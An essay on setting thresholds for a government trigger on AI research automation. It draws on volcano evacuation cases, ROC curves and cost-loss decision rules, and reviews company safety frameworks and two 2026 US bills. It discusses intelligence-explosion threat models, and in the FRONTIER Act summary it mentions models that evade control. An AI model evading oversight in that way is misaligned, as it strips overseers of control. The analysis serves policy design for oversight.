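# How sensitive should an AI research automation trigger be? Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

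## The two ways a warning can be wrong

An AI research automation trigger is a rule under which a government acts once AI systems do a certain amount of the work of developing AI. The worry is that using AI to build better AI could speed up progress until governments no longer have time to react. The action could range from requiring a report from the companies to limiting their research. Nobody has yet seen such an acceleration, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how much evidence is enough, and can err by acting on a false alarm or by missing a real warning. Officials responsible for people living near volcanoes face the same choice, and two cases nine years apart ended in opposite errors.

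### Guadeloupe and Armero

The observatory at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month. The count began to climb in July 1975 and passed 600 in March 1976. On 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded, and some 25,000 people left their homes without waiting for an order. The explosion was driven by steam, but people feared a magmatic eruption, in which fresh molten rock reaches the surface, as had happened on nearby Martinique in 1902.

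*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) describes what followed. On 10 August the volcanologist John Tomblin put the probability that magma was present at 0.25, and the probability of a large eruption if it was present at 0.5, for a combined probability of one in eight. Two days later, fresh volcanic glass was reported in the ash, a sign that new magma lay close to the surface. On 15 August the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered 73,600 people to evacuate, and about 2,000 refused. The next day he put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

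No magmatic eruption came. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions over nine months and killed nobody. The "fresh" glass turned out to be from an eruption of about 1530. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost about 342 million US dollars at 1976 exchange rates, according to Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*. More than thirty years later, Beauducel and Besson (2008) reported in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* that the population still felt the evacuation had been unnecessary, and that winning back people's confidence remained a priority for the observatory.

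It is less clear that the evacuation was a bad decision. Hincks and colleagues asked seven volcanologists how strongly each kind of sign points to rising magma, then calculated the probability of an eruption using only the observations available in 1976. For 31 August 1976, they got a probability of about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption and 0.5 for no eruption. The experts admitted that they could not fully forget what volcanologists had learned since. Still, a 40 percent chance of a devastating eruption is a reasonable basis for moving people. Hincks and colleagues conclude that a formal case could have supported the evacuation, though the prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000 had no such support.

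Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, is a volcano with an ice cap, and the town of Armero stood on the plain below it. Climbers started reporting earthquakes and gas plumes in December 1984. Tomblin, by then with the United Nations disaster relief office, inspected the mountain in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a risk map and an evacuation plan. By August the instruments were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of a US study of the disaster, reports that the Colombian geological institute said earthquakes like these had accompanied large eruptions about 25 percent of the time. In both its October and November maps, the institute predicted that all of Armero would be inundated. The Colombian Congress complained that efforts to raise awareness might scare the public.

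Ash began to fall on Armero in the late afternoon of 13 November. Radio announcers and a priest reportedly urged people to stay calm. The main eruption started shortly after nine in the evening and melted part of the ice cap, and the water gathered soil and rock as it ran down the river valleys. A regional civil defence director tried to radio an evacuation order to the town at about 9:45 but could not get through. The mud arrived sometime after eleven. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) estimates that local officials may have had up to an hour and three quarters to sound a general alarm, and that many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour. The executive summary of the Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991) gives estimates of 20,000 to 24,000 dead at Armero and up to 1,800 more near the town of Chinchiná.

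*The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) lists a refusal to bear a false alarm among the immediate causes of the disaster. The government would not accept the economic or political damage of evacuating early, which made catastrophe, in Voight's words, "a calculated risk". Several other things failed at the same time, including the radio and an emergency plan that officials were due to review two days later.

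The two governments faced broadly comparable odds, one in eight on Guadeloupe before the mistaken glass report and roughly one in four at Ruiz, though the figures measure slightly different things. Yet France evacuated Guadeloupe, where the odds were lower, while Colombia waited. The French president had asked for a policy of zero risk, whereas in Colombia the pressure was against evacuating.

### Why AI research might run away

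AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. A government would want warning of fast acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the older name, "intelligence explosion". Its 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies automating their own research.

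The mechanism is a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they amount to a larger research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

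Four frictions push against the loop, and the evidence on them is uneven.

The best-studied obstacle is diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on *r*, the economists' symbol for the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, and if it is exactly 1, progress holds its pace. Above 1, the growing workforce more than offsets diminishing returns, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. By their calculation, these values would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. The estimates are highly uncertain and come from years when people did most of the research.

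Research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments can already predict some results at larger scale, and more research might improve the predictions. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. AI systems can also learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answer quickly, which suits coding and AI research much better than biology.

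Tasks that resist automation could also hold up everything else. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome these bottlenecks, but there are no data on which tasks will cause them. Finally, some steps take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model without starting again, but it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

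Only one of the four frictions has numbers that bear directly on whether the loop accelerates, and those numbers are shaky. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude that an explosion is possible and deserves preparation. That seems about right, and it makes a trigger worth having, because the case is too strong to ignore but doesn't justify drastic action today.

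Automation is well under way. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September safety documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published a higher figure on 5 November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this because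 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Five days later, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Even a true doubling would fall well short of fast acceleration, which means years of progress in months. Human researchers also still control the work.

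### Indicators, thresholds and four outcomes

A trigger is a rule under which a government takes an action (the response) when an indicator reaches a certain value (the threshold). An indicator is a measured quantity that the government treats as evidence about fast acceleration, such as the share of research tasks that AI leads or the rate at which benchmark scores rise.

METR estimated that progress was running at 1.9 times its earlier pace, but the true figure could plausibly be 1.5 or 2.8. If a law required action at twice the earlier pace, this estimate would not set off the trigger, and a real warning might be missed. If the threshold were 1.8, the same estimate would set it off, and that might be a false alarm.

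Whether it fires or not, the trigger may be right or wrong, which makes four outcomes:

| | Fast acceleration is under way or imminent | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires in time** | Hit | False alarm (as on Guadeloupe) |
| **Trigger stays silent or fires too late** | Missed warning (as at Armero) | Correct silence |

A warning that comes too late for the response to work should count as a missed one. People sent radio messages toward Armero that night, the last of them when the mud was already on its way, but the messages saved few lives.

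With AI, correct warnings are also harder to tell apart from false alarms afterwards. Evacuating a town doesn't affect the volcano, so people learn whether it erupts. But a limit on AI research might prevent the acceleration it was meant to guard against, and a correct warning would then look much like a false alarm.

Two rates describe how well a trigger performs. The hit rate is how often the trigger fires when the event is real, and the false alarm rate is how often it fires when the event isn't. The false alarm rate is different from the share of alarms that are false, though the two are easy to confuse. If the event is rare, a trigger with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong most of the times it fires, because there are many more occasions for a false alarm than for a hit.

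### Moving the threshold and improving the indicator

Lowering a threshold catches more real events but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The two volcanoes make a crude test, and no threshold on monthly earthquake counts gets both cases right. The August 1985 figures for Ruiz come to roughly 150 to 600 earthquakes a month, while La Soufrière had nearly 6,000 in August 1976. A threshold of 100 a month would have triggered warnings at both volcanoes, correctly at Ruiz and falsely on Guadeloupe. A threshold of 7,000 would have triggered neither, so Guadeloupe would have avoided its evacuation but Armero would have had no warning. A threshold of 1,000 would have produced both errors, because the volcano with more earthquakes was the one that did not have the large eruption. The instruments differed and two volcanoes are a tiny sample, so this doesn't show whether earthquake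 counts are a good indicator in general.

A better indicator might have prevented the false alarm at La Soufrière. The report of fresh glass in the ash was the one observation that seemed to show magma near the surface, and Hincks and colleagues describe its influence on the management of the crisis as pivotal. On 19 September, a laboratory at Los Alamos reported no fresh glass in the ash of 8 July. If analysts had read the ash correctly in August, the case for evacuating Guadeloupe would have been weaker, without anyone having to respond more slowly at a volcano where magma really was rising.

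We can quantify both effects with a hypothetical blood test. Suppose healthy people average 10 units of some protein, sick people average 12, and readings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Test | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 2 | 10 | 84% | 50% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 11 | 69% | 31% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 12 | 50% | 16% |
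| Standard deviation 1 | 11 | 84% | 16% |

In the first three rows, the doctor changes only the threshold, and each drop in false alarms also means fewer hits. In the last row, the test itself is more precise. It detects as many sick patients as the old test did at its most sensitive setting, with about a third as many false alarms.

Radar engineers in the Second World War developed a way to graph this trade-off, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the trigger never fires and both rates are zero, to the top right, where it is so low that the trigger always fires and both rates are 100%. For a worthless indicator, which does no better than chance, the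 curve is a straight diagonal between those corners. The better the indicator, the further the curve bows toward the top left, where the trigger catches every real event and never fires without one. A government can move along its curve by changing the threshold, but it needs better measurement to get onto a higher one.

Doctors can plot such a curve from thousands of patients. AI research automation has no past cases of fast acceleration, so any hit rate has to come from models and judgement.

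Even if a government knew the curve perfectly, it would still have to choose a point on it. Chan and colleagues recommend stronger reporting and auditing for companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of research ability or exceed "some meaningful threshold" of it. They tell policymakers to weigh the trade-offs in setting such thresholds but do not work them out. To do that, a government has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely fast acceleration is, what it would lose by acting unnecessarily, and what it would lose by acting too late.

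## Naming the event and the response

No one can make any of these estimates until the government has decided what event it is guarding against and what it will do when the trigger fires.

The response matters because some actions need much more evidence than others. The first few months of earthquakes and gas at Nevado del Ruiz were ample reason to buy seismographs, but they could not have justified evacuating Armero. Similarly, a government could reasonably demand a report based on METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, since a mistaken demand wastes only some staff time. Stopping the company's research for months on the same estimate would be much harder to defend, so a threshold of 1.8 might be right for requiring a report but far too low for ordering a halt.

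Naming the event matters because "AI research automation" can mean several things that need not happen together. AI systems might become able to do all of a company's research without speeding up progress much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, considers it possible that full automation would only keep the present trend going. The pace of progress might also double well before AI can replace every researcher. A government that hasn't chosen among these events can't say how probable its event is or check afterwards whether its trigger was right.

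### Anthropic's threshold

The most detailed definition is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy's threshold for automated research had three wordings between February and July 2026.

The February wording, in version 3.0, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was unclear. Anthropic (2026) explained when it issued version 3.1 on 2 April that it had meant AI capabilities as a whole advancing twice as fast, but that the phrase could also mean researchers becoming twice as productive.

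The difference is large. In the company's own illustration, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms only, while computing power grew as before, the gain would be 3 × 9, or 27, which is one and a half times the normal pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve even that, because they would still have to share the same computers for their experiments. Someone who read the February wording the second way would have declared the threshold crossed much too early.

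Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, dealt with a different problem. The April text compared the pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI kept it steady. By the April wording, AI has doubled the rate of progress, even though the pace has not changed. The July wording adds that progress must also be twice the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might well stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process. The July text also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", where the April text required only that it "could" follow. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross.

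The threshold is also met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an older, lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. In November the company announced that it had met the doubling threshold. It based this partly on forecasts, which the policy permits because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

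If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work inside the company and use AI to search the logs for problems, run ambitious security projects, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It commits to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, its safeguards are weaker than its competitors', and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk well. Neither situation seems likely while several companies are racing each other, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

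### Google's two levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, divides the event into two levels. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. Google doesn't quantify "substantially". A model reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The framework also has lower warning levels, meant to show that a model is getting close.

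The split accounts for the possibility that AI speeds up progress without replacing everyone. But a government that copied the acceleration level would be acting after the acceleration had begun, and whether that is soon enough depends on how fast AI progresses afterwards. Anthropic's wording allows for earlier action, but the decision then rests on a forecast.

Google's main response is to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It recommends level 3 on the research organisation RAND's scale of security levels for acceleration and level 4 for automation, but says level 4 makes sense only if the whole industry adopts it. Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or puts it to a high-risk use internally, but not to continue developing it. Exempting development is sensible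 for most dangers, since a model nobody uses does little harm. But with fast acceleration, the development itself is the danger, so it matters a lot whether Google counts automated research as a high-risk internal use.

Google aims to inform governments if a model at one of these levels poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It has not said it would inform them if it thinks it has dealt with the risk. At both companies, the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed work for the company that would have to slow down.

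### Two bills and a plan

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two relevant bills in the summer of 2026. One names an event close to the right one but sets out a weak response, while the other has a strong response to a different event.

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. It would require developers of AI models chosen by the Secretary of Commerce to report several kinds of incident or capability to the Secretary within seven days. They would have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if they know or reasonably believe that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The clause applies whether or not the model has been released, which matters because a company would use its newest models on its own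 research first.

"Unprompted" is a strange condition, and the bill does not define it. AI systems now mostly do research tasks that engineers give them. Read literally, the clause would miss an AI workforce that was transforming the company's research on instructions from its staff. Without the word, the clause might apply too easily. "Materially accelerate" is a low threshold, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has already crossed it. That would be fine for a reporting rule, provided nobody later attached harsher consequences to the same words.

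The bill is ambiguous about what may follow a report. No government could use a report's contents to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. But agencies could use them to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. A limit on research would be both regulation and prevention. If Congress wants the report to lead to stronger action, it should specify which rule takes precedence.

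Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and either could be renewed only on a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

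The difficulty is the definition of catastrophe, which requires a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with certain weapons, carry out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Suppose a company's AI systems achieve two years of progress in six months while doing exactly as they are told, and nobody has been hurt. The Secretary would have to argue that the acceleration creates a foreseeable risk of one of the listed incidents and that this risk is already "present or impending", and would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. The argument might succeed, but a company with good lawyers could raise many objections.

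*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes the related complaint that the government would learn of many events but could act only on large ones. A company would have to report losing control of a model, for example, even if no harm followed. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants Congress to add tools for making companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. For research automation, most of the useful action would come at this stage.

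Neither bill was close to becoming law by the autumn. Both had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed Moran as the only sponsor of his. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new majority's AI policy was still unclear. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress sits in January lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

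IFP has a plan that falls between reporting and emergency orders. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found the word vague and proposed a definition. The government would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as bringing existing AI to more customers, building new applications, making further automation safer, or helping society cope with it. AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

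These measures are attractive because a false alarm would waste less. Computers no longer used for research can serve customers instead, and safety work keeps some of its value even if fast acceleration never comes. But IFP does not define the event that would trigger them. It leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the Department of Commerce, and passing one would only lead the government to consider acting. IFP wants the guidelines written in advance because there may be no time to write them later, but it does not argue that automation already justifies such measures.

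No trigger of this kind appears to be in force in the United States. According to IFP, the government and the leading companies have not agreed on any guidelines for an explosion in capabilities driven by automated research. Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to make disclosures specific to research automation.

### A ladder of responses

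A government has more choices than reporting and halting. Six responses are set out below, with rough judgements about what each involves.

| Response | Can the government undo it? | How soon does it take effect? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the government | Yes, though officials can't unlearn a trade secret | Days | Company staff, and the officials who read it |
| Auditors embedded in the company | Yes, they can leave | Weeks, before they know enough to be useful | The company, which gives up some secrecy, and whoever pays the auditors |
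| Formal review | Yes, if research continues meanwhile | Weeks to months | The company and the reviewers |
| Limit on scaling up | The limit yes, the lost time no | At once, if the company obeys | The company and its investors, and people who would have benefited from better AI sooner |
| International notification | No | Hours | The country that gives the warning, which reveals something about its own position |
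| Halt | The order yes, the lost time and any lost lead no | At once, if the company obeys | As for a limit, but more so, along with safety researchers who need the newest models |

Moran's bill allows seven days for a report and calls for faster reports where serious harm is imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organisations would review the largest companies' safeguards. If a reviewer found that its earlier assessment no longer held, the company would have seven days to say how it would respond, and the reviewer would have another seven to judge whether that response was enough. The government would have both answers within 21 days of the company receiving the finding. This schedule is quick, but it assumes that the reviewer already knows the company. METR needed 11 weeks to investigate Anthropic. IFP would have CAISI place its own staff inside the companies, and one good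 reason to do that early is that a later review could then draw on what those staff had learned.

The same legal power can impose a limit or a halt. An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover all or part of a model's development, and would bind the company as soon as it was served. A limit lets research continue at its present scale, so experiments finish and teams stay together, while a halt leaves experiments unfinished and breaks up teams. The longer a halt lasts, the less of the research remains to be restarted.

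Both have a downside that depends on what others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and it gave this as its reason for no longer making unconditional promises about its safeguards. A government can address this problem at home by binding every large company at once, but the problem remains between countries. IFP accepts that enforcement only within the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

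International notification is hard to place on the ladder because it takes almost no effort to send but can't be taken back. A foreign government that hears an American company is about to pull far ahead might become more careful or tell its own companies to hurry. IFP recommends using the existing AI dialogue between the United States and China to prepare joint guidelines, and a warning would probably be safer once both sides had agreed what it meant.

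### One trigger in full

As a worked example, suppose the United States adopts the following trigger. Every setting is an assumption, chosen so that we can put numbers to the example.

| Term | Assumed setting |
|---|---|
| Event | AI progress at a company covers two years' worth of ordinary progress in six months or less, mainly because AI is doing the research |
| Time window | The event is under way, or will begin within six months |
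| Response | Large AI companies may not scale up automated research while a review takes place |
| Duration | Six months, ending automatically unless the government makes a new finding |
| Who declares it | The Secretary of Commerce, in writing, on the advice of CAISI |

"Ordinary progress", which borrows from Anthropic's July wording, means the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. The event is progress at four times that pace. In Anthropic's illustration, capabilities would grow by a factor of 81 in six months instead of two years. A doubling of the pace would not qualify, so Anthropic's announcement in November would not by itself mean that the event had arrived, though it would be evidence that the event might be coming.

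The time window matches the length of the response. Fast acceleration might be likely over ten years, but a six-month limit imposed today would do little about an acceleration that begins in the eighth year. The decision therefore depends on the probability that fast acceleration is happening now or will start while the limit is in place. If the danger looks further off, the government can wait and reassess later.

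The limit bars a company from increasing the computing power it gives to AI-led research above the level on the day of the declaration, and from using a more capable model for that research. The restriction on models is necessary because better models do more research on the same computers, so a cap on computing power alone would not stop the feedback loop. The FRONTIER Act deals with a similar loophole by extending an emergency order to models derived from the one named in the order. Companies could keep serving customers and use any amount of computing power for safety research, which follows IFP's idea of moving resources instead of idling them. Inspectors would have to watch for capabilities research labeled as safety research.

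We assume the limit covers companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which have revenues above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller companies probably lack the computers to run an automated research workforce on the scale that matters.

Six months is long enough for two consecutive investigations of the length METR needed, with about a month to spare. It is longer than the FRONTIER Act would allow without a renewal, since a provisional order and a final order together last at most 135 days. The trigger would also need its own legal basis, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits research automation badly.

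The Secretary declares the event because the companies have too much at stake. A company may want to announce an acceleration to impress investors, or keep quiet about one to avoid a limit. Its own declaration is useful evidence and, under this trigger, would go to CAISI with the other evidence, but would not be decisive.

The specification still lacks a threshold for how probable the event must be before the Secretary acts. That threshold depends on how much would be lost by restricting research for six months if the alarm were false, and on how much harm the limit could prevent if the alarm were true.

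## Turning two costs into a threshold

Let C be the cost of responding needlessly, and let B be the loss avoided by responding when fast acceleration is real, minus the cost of the response.

### The break-even probability

Suppose fast acceleration would do damage D if the government waited, and responding in time would reduce the total loss to D − B. If there is no fast acceleration, waiting costs nothing and responding costs C.

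| | Fast acceleration is real | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Respond** | D − B | C |
| **Wait** | D | 0 |

Let p be the probability that fast acceleration is real. The expected loss from waiting is p × D, and the expected loss from responding is p × (D − B) + (1 − p) × C. Responding comes out cheaper when

(1 − p) × C < p × B

The left side is the chance of a false alarm times its cost, and the right side is the chance of a correct alarm times what it saves. They are equal at the break-even probability:

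p* = C / (C + B)

The government should respond if p is above p* and wait if it is below. In the running example, C is 1 and B is 9, where one unit is the cost of a needless six-month limit, so p* is 10 percent. If the government responds on ten occasions when p is exactly 10 percent, on average it wastes 1 unit on nine of them and saves 9 units on the other, so it breaks even.

Only the loss ratio, B divided by C, affects the answer. The government doesn't need to price either cost in dollars if it can say roughly how many times larger one is than the other.

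Weather forecasters have long used this rule, which is called the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone who might lose L to bad weather, such as ice on a road, can pay C for protection. If the protection works completely, it is worth buying when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. This is the same rule because protection prevents the loss of L but costs C, so B equals L − C.

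Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep at $200 each, ignoring a real alarm costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. As many as 90 percent of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

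Doctors use a version of this threshold to decide when to treat a patient. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with bringing it into medicine in 1975. They compared the benefit of treating a sick patient with the harm of treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the resulting threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which is p* in another form. The threshold varies a lot between diseases. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out, a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

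The costs are often harder to estimate than the probability. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with the probability and working out how large the loss ratio would have to be to justify acting. They consider a healthy woman of 40 who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 percent chance of developing them. Treating her now makes sense only if failing to treat a real infection is at least 16 times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, so they would wait.

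By the same calculation, the Guadeloupe evacuation was worthwhile at Tomblin's odds of one in eight if it would have avoided a loss at least seven times its cost. The evacuation cost $342 million, so that loss would be about $2.4 billion, or some $33,000 for each person ordered to leave. If a large eruption would have killed a substantial share of the people who stayed, most governments would consider that price acceptable. The prefect didn't have the final bill in August 1976, but he could have asked whether the avoidable loss was nearer to 2 or 200 times the cost.

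### A response that would not work

The total damage, D, does not affect p*, because the government suffers the unavoidable part either way. This is easy to forget when the possible disaster is very large.

At Armero, D was the destruction of the town. An evacuation order that afternoon could have saved most of the inhabitants, so B was very large. The order radioed that night never got through, so its B was zero, though the town was in just as much danger.

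A partly effective response falls in between. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a formula with the treatment's effectiveness in the denominator, so a drug that works half as well needs twice the probability of disease to justify it. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) also extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to treatments that sometimes fail.

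Suppose also that a perfectly effective research limit would prevent losses of 10 units and that it costs 1 unit whether or not fast acceleration is real. These assumptions reproduce the B of 9 in the running example.

| Share of the 10 units that the limit prevents | B | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 4 | 20% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 100% |

If the limit prevents less than a tenth of the loss, the government shouldn't impose it even when fast acceleration is certain. It needs a different response, because no threshold would make the limit worthwhile.

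Evasion and foreign competition could both weaken a limit on research. Even if everyone complied, the limit might only delay fast acceleration by six months. It would then avoid only the harm that people had used those six months to prevent.

### From a probability to an indicator reading

The Secretary can't observe p directly. She has only indicator readings, and needs to know which of them push p above p*.

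It is easiest to do this with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence changes the odds through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is if fast acceleration is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form: the odds after a reading are the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To justify a response, the likelihood ratio must therefore exceed

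odds of p* ÷ prior odds

In the running example, suppose officials put the probability of fast acceleration at 4 percent, or odds of 1 to 24, before they look at the indicator. The threshold probability p* corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Dividing 1/9 by 1/24 gives 2.67, so the Secretary should act on any reading that is at least 2.67 times as probable with fast acceleration as without it.

To find that reading, assume that analysts have combined the available measurements into a single score. Without fast acceleration, scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With fast acceleration, the curve has the same width but an average of 1.5. The likelihood ratio for a score x is e^(1.5x − 1.125). A score of 0.75, halfway between the averages, is equally probable either way, so its ratio is 1. The ratio reaches 2.67 at a score of 1.40, which becomes the trigger's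 threshold.

With this threshold, the trigger has a hit rate of 54 percent and a false alarm rate of 8 percent. Fast acceleration would occur in 40 of 1,000 such six-month periods. The trigger would catch about 22 of these, miss about 18, and raise about 77 false alarms in the other 960. Only about 22 percent of its alarms would be correct.

This is the best setting for these costs, even though false alarms outnumber hits. They do so because the event is rare and each miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The false alarms and misses together cost about 243 units over the 1,000 periods, compared with 360 for never responding and 960 for always responding. If a minister insisted that at least half of all alarms be right, the threshold would have to rise to about 2.45. The trigger would then catch only 17 percent of real events, and the total cost would rise to about 305.

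The 22 percent is an average over all alarms. A score just above 1.40 means a probability just over 10 percent, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Officials who announce an alarm should give the probability for the actual score, since "the trigger has fired" could mean any probability from just over 10 percent to near certainty.

Changing the assumed B moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumed B (C = 1, prior 4%) | p* | Required likelihood ratio | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
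|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 6.00 | 1.94 | 33% | 3% | 35% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.67 | 1.40 | 54% | 8% | 22% |
| 49 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.27 | 89% | 39% | 9% |

When B is 49, the prior probability of 4 percent is already above p*, so the government should impose the limit unless the indicator scores below 0.27. The default is now to impose the limit, although the indicator's accuracy hasn't changed.

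The prior matters as much as the costs, because halving the prior odds raises the required likelihood ratio as much as halving B does. Officials who put the prior at 1 percent instead of 4, but agreed about everything else, would need a likelihood ratio of 11. That would put their threshold at 2.35, and they would catch about a fifth of real events. Officials who disagree about the threshold may therefore be disagreeing about how likely fast acceleration is.

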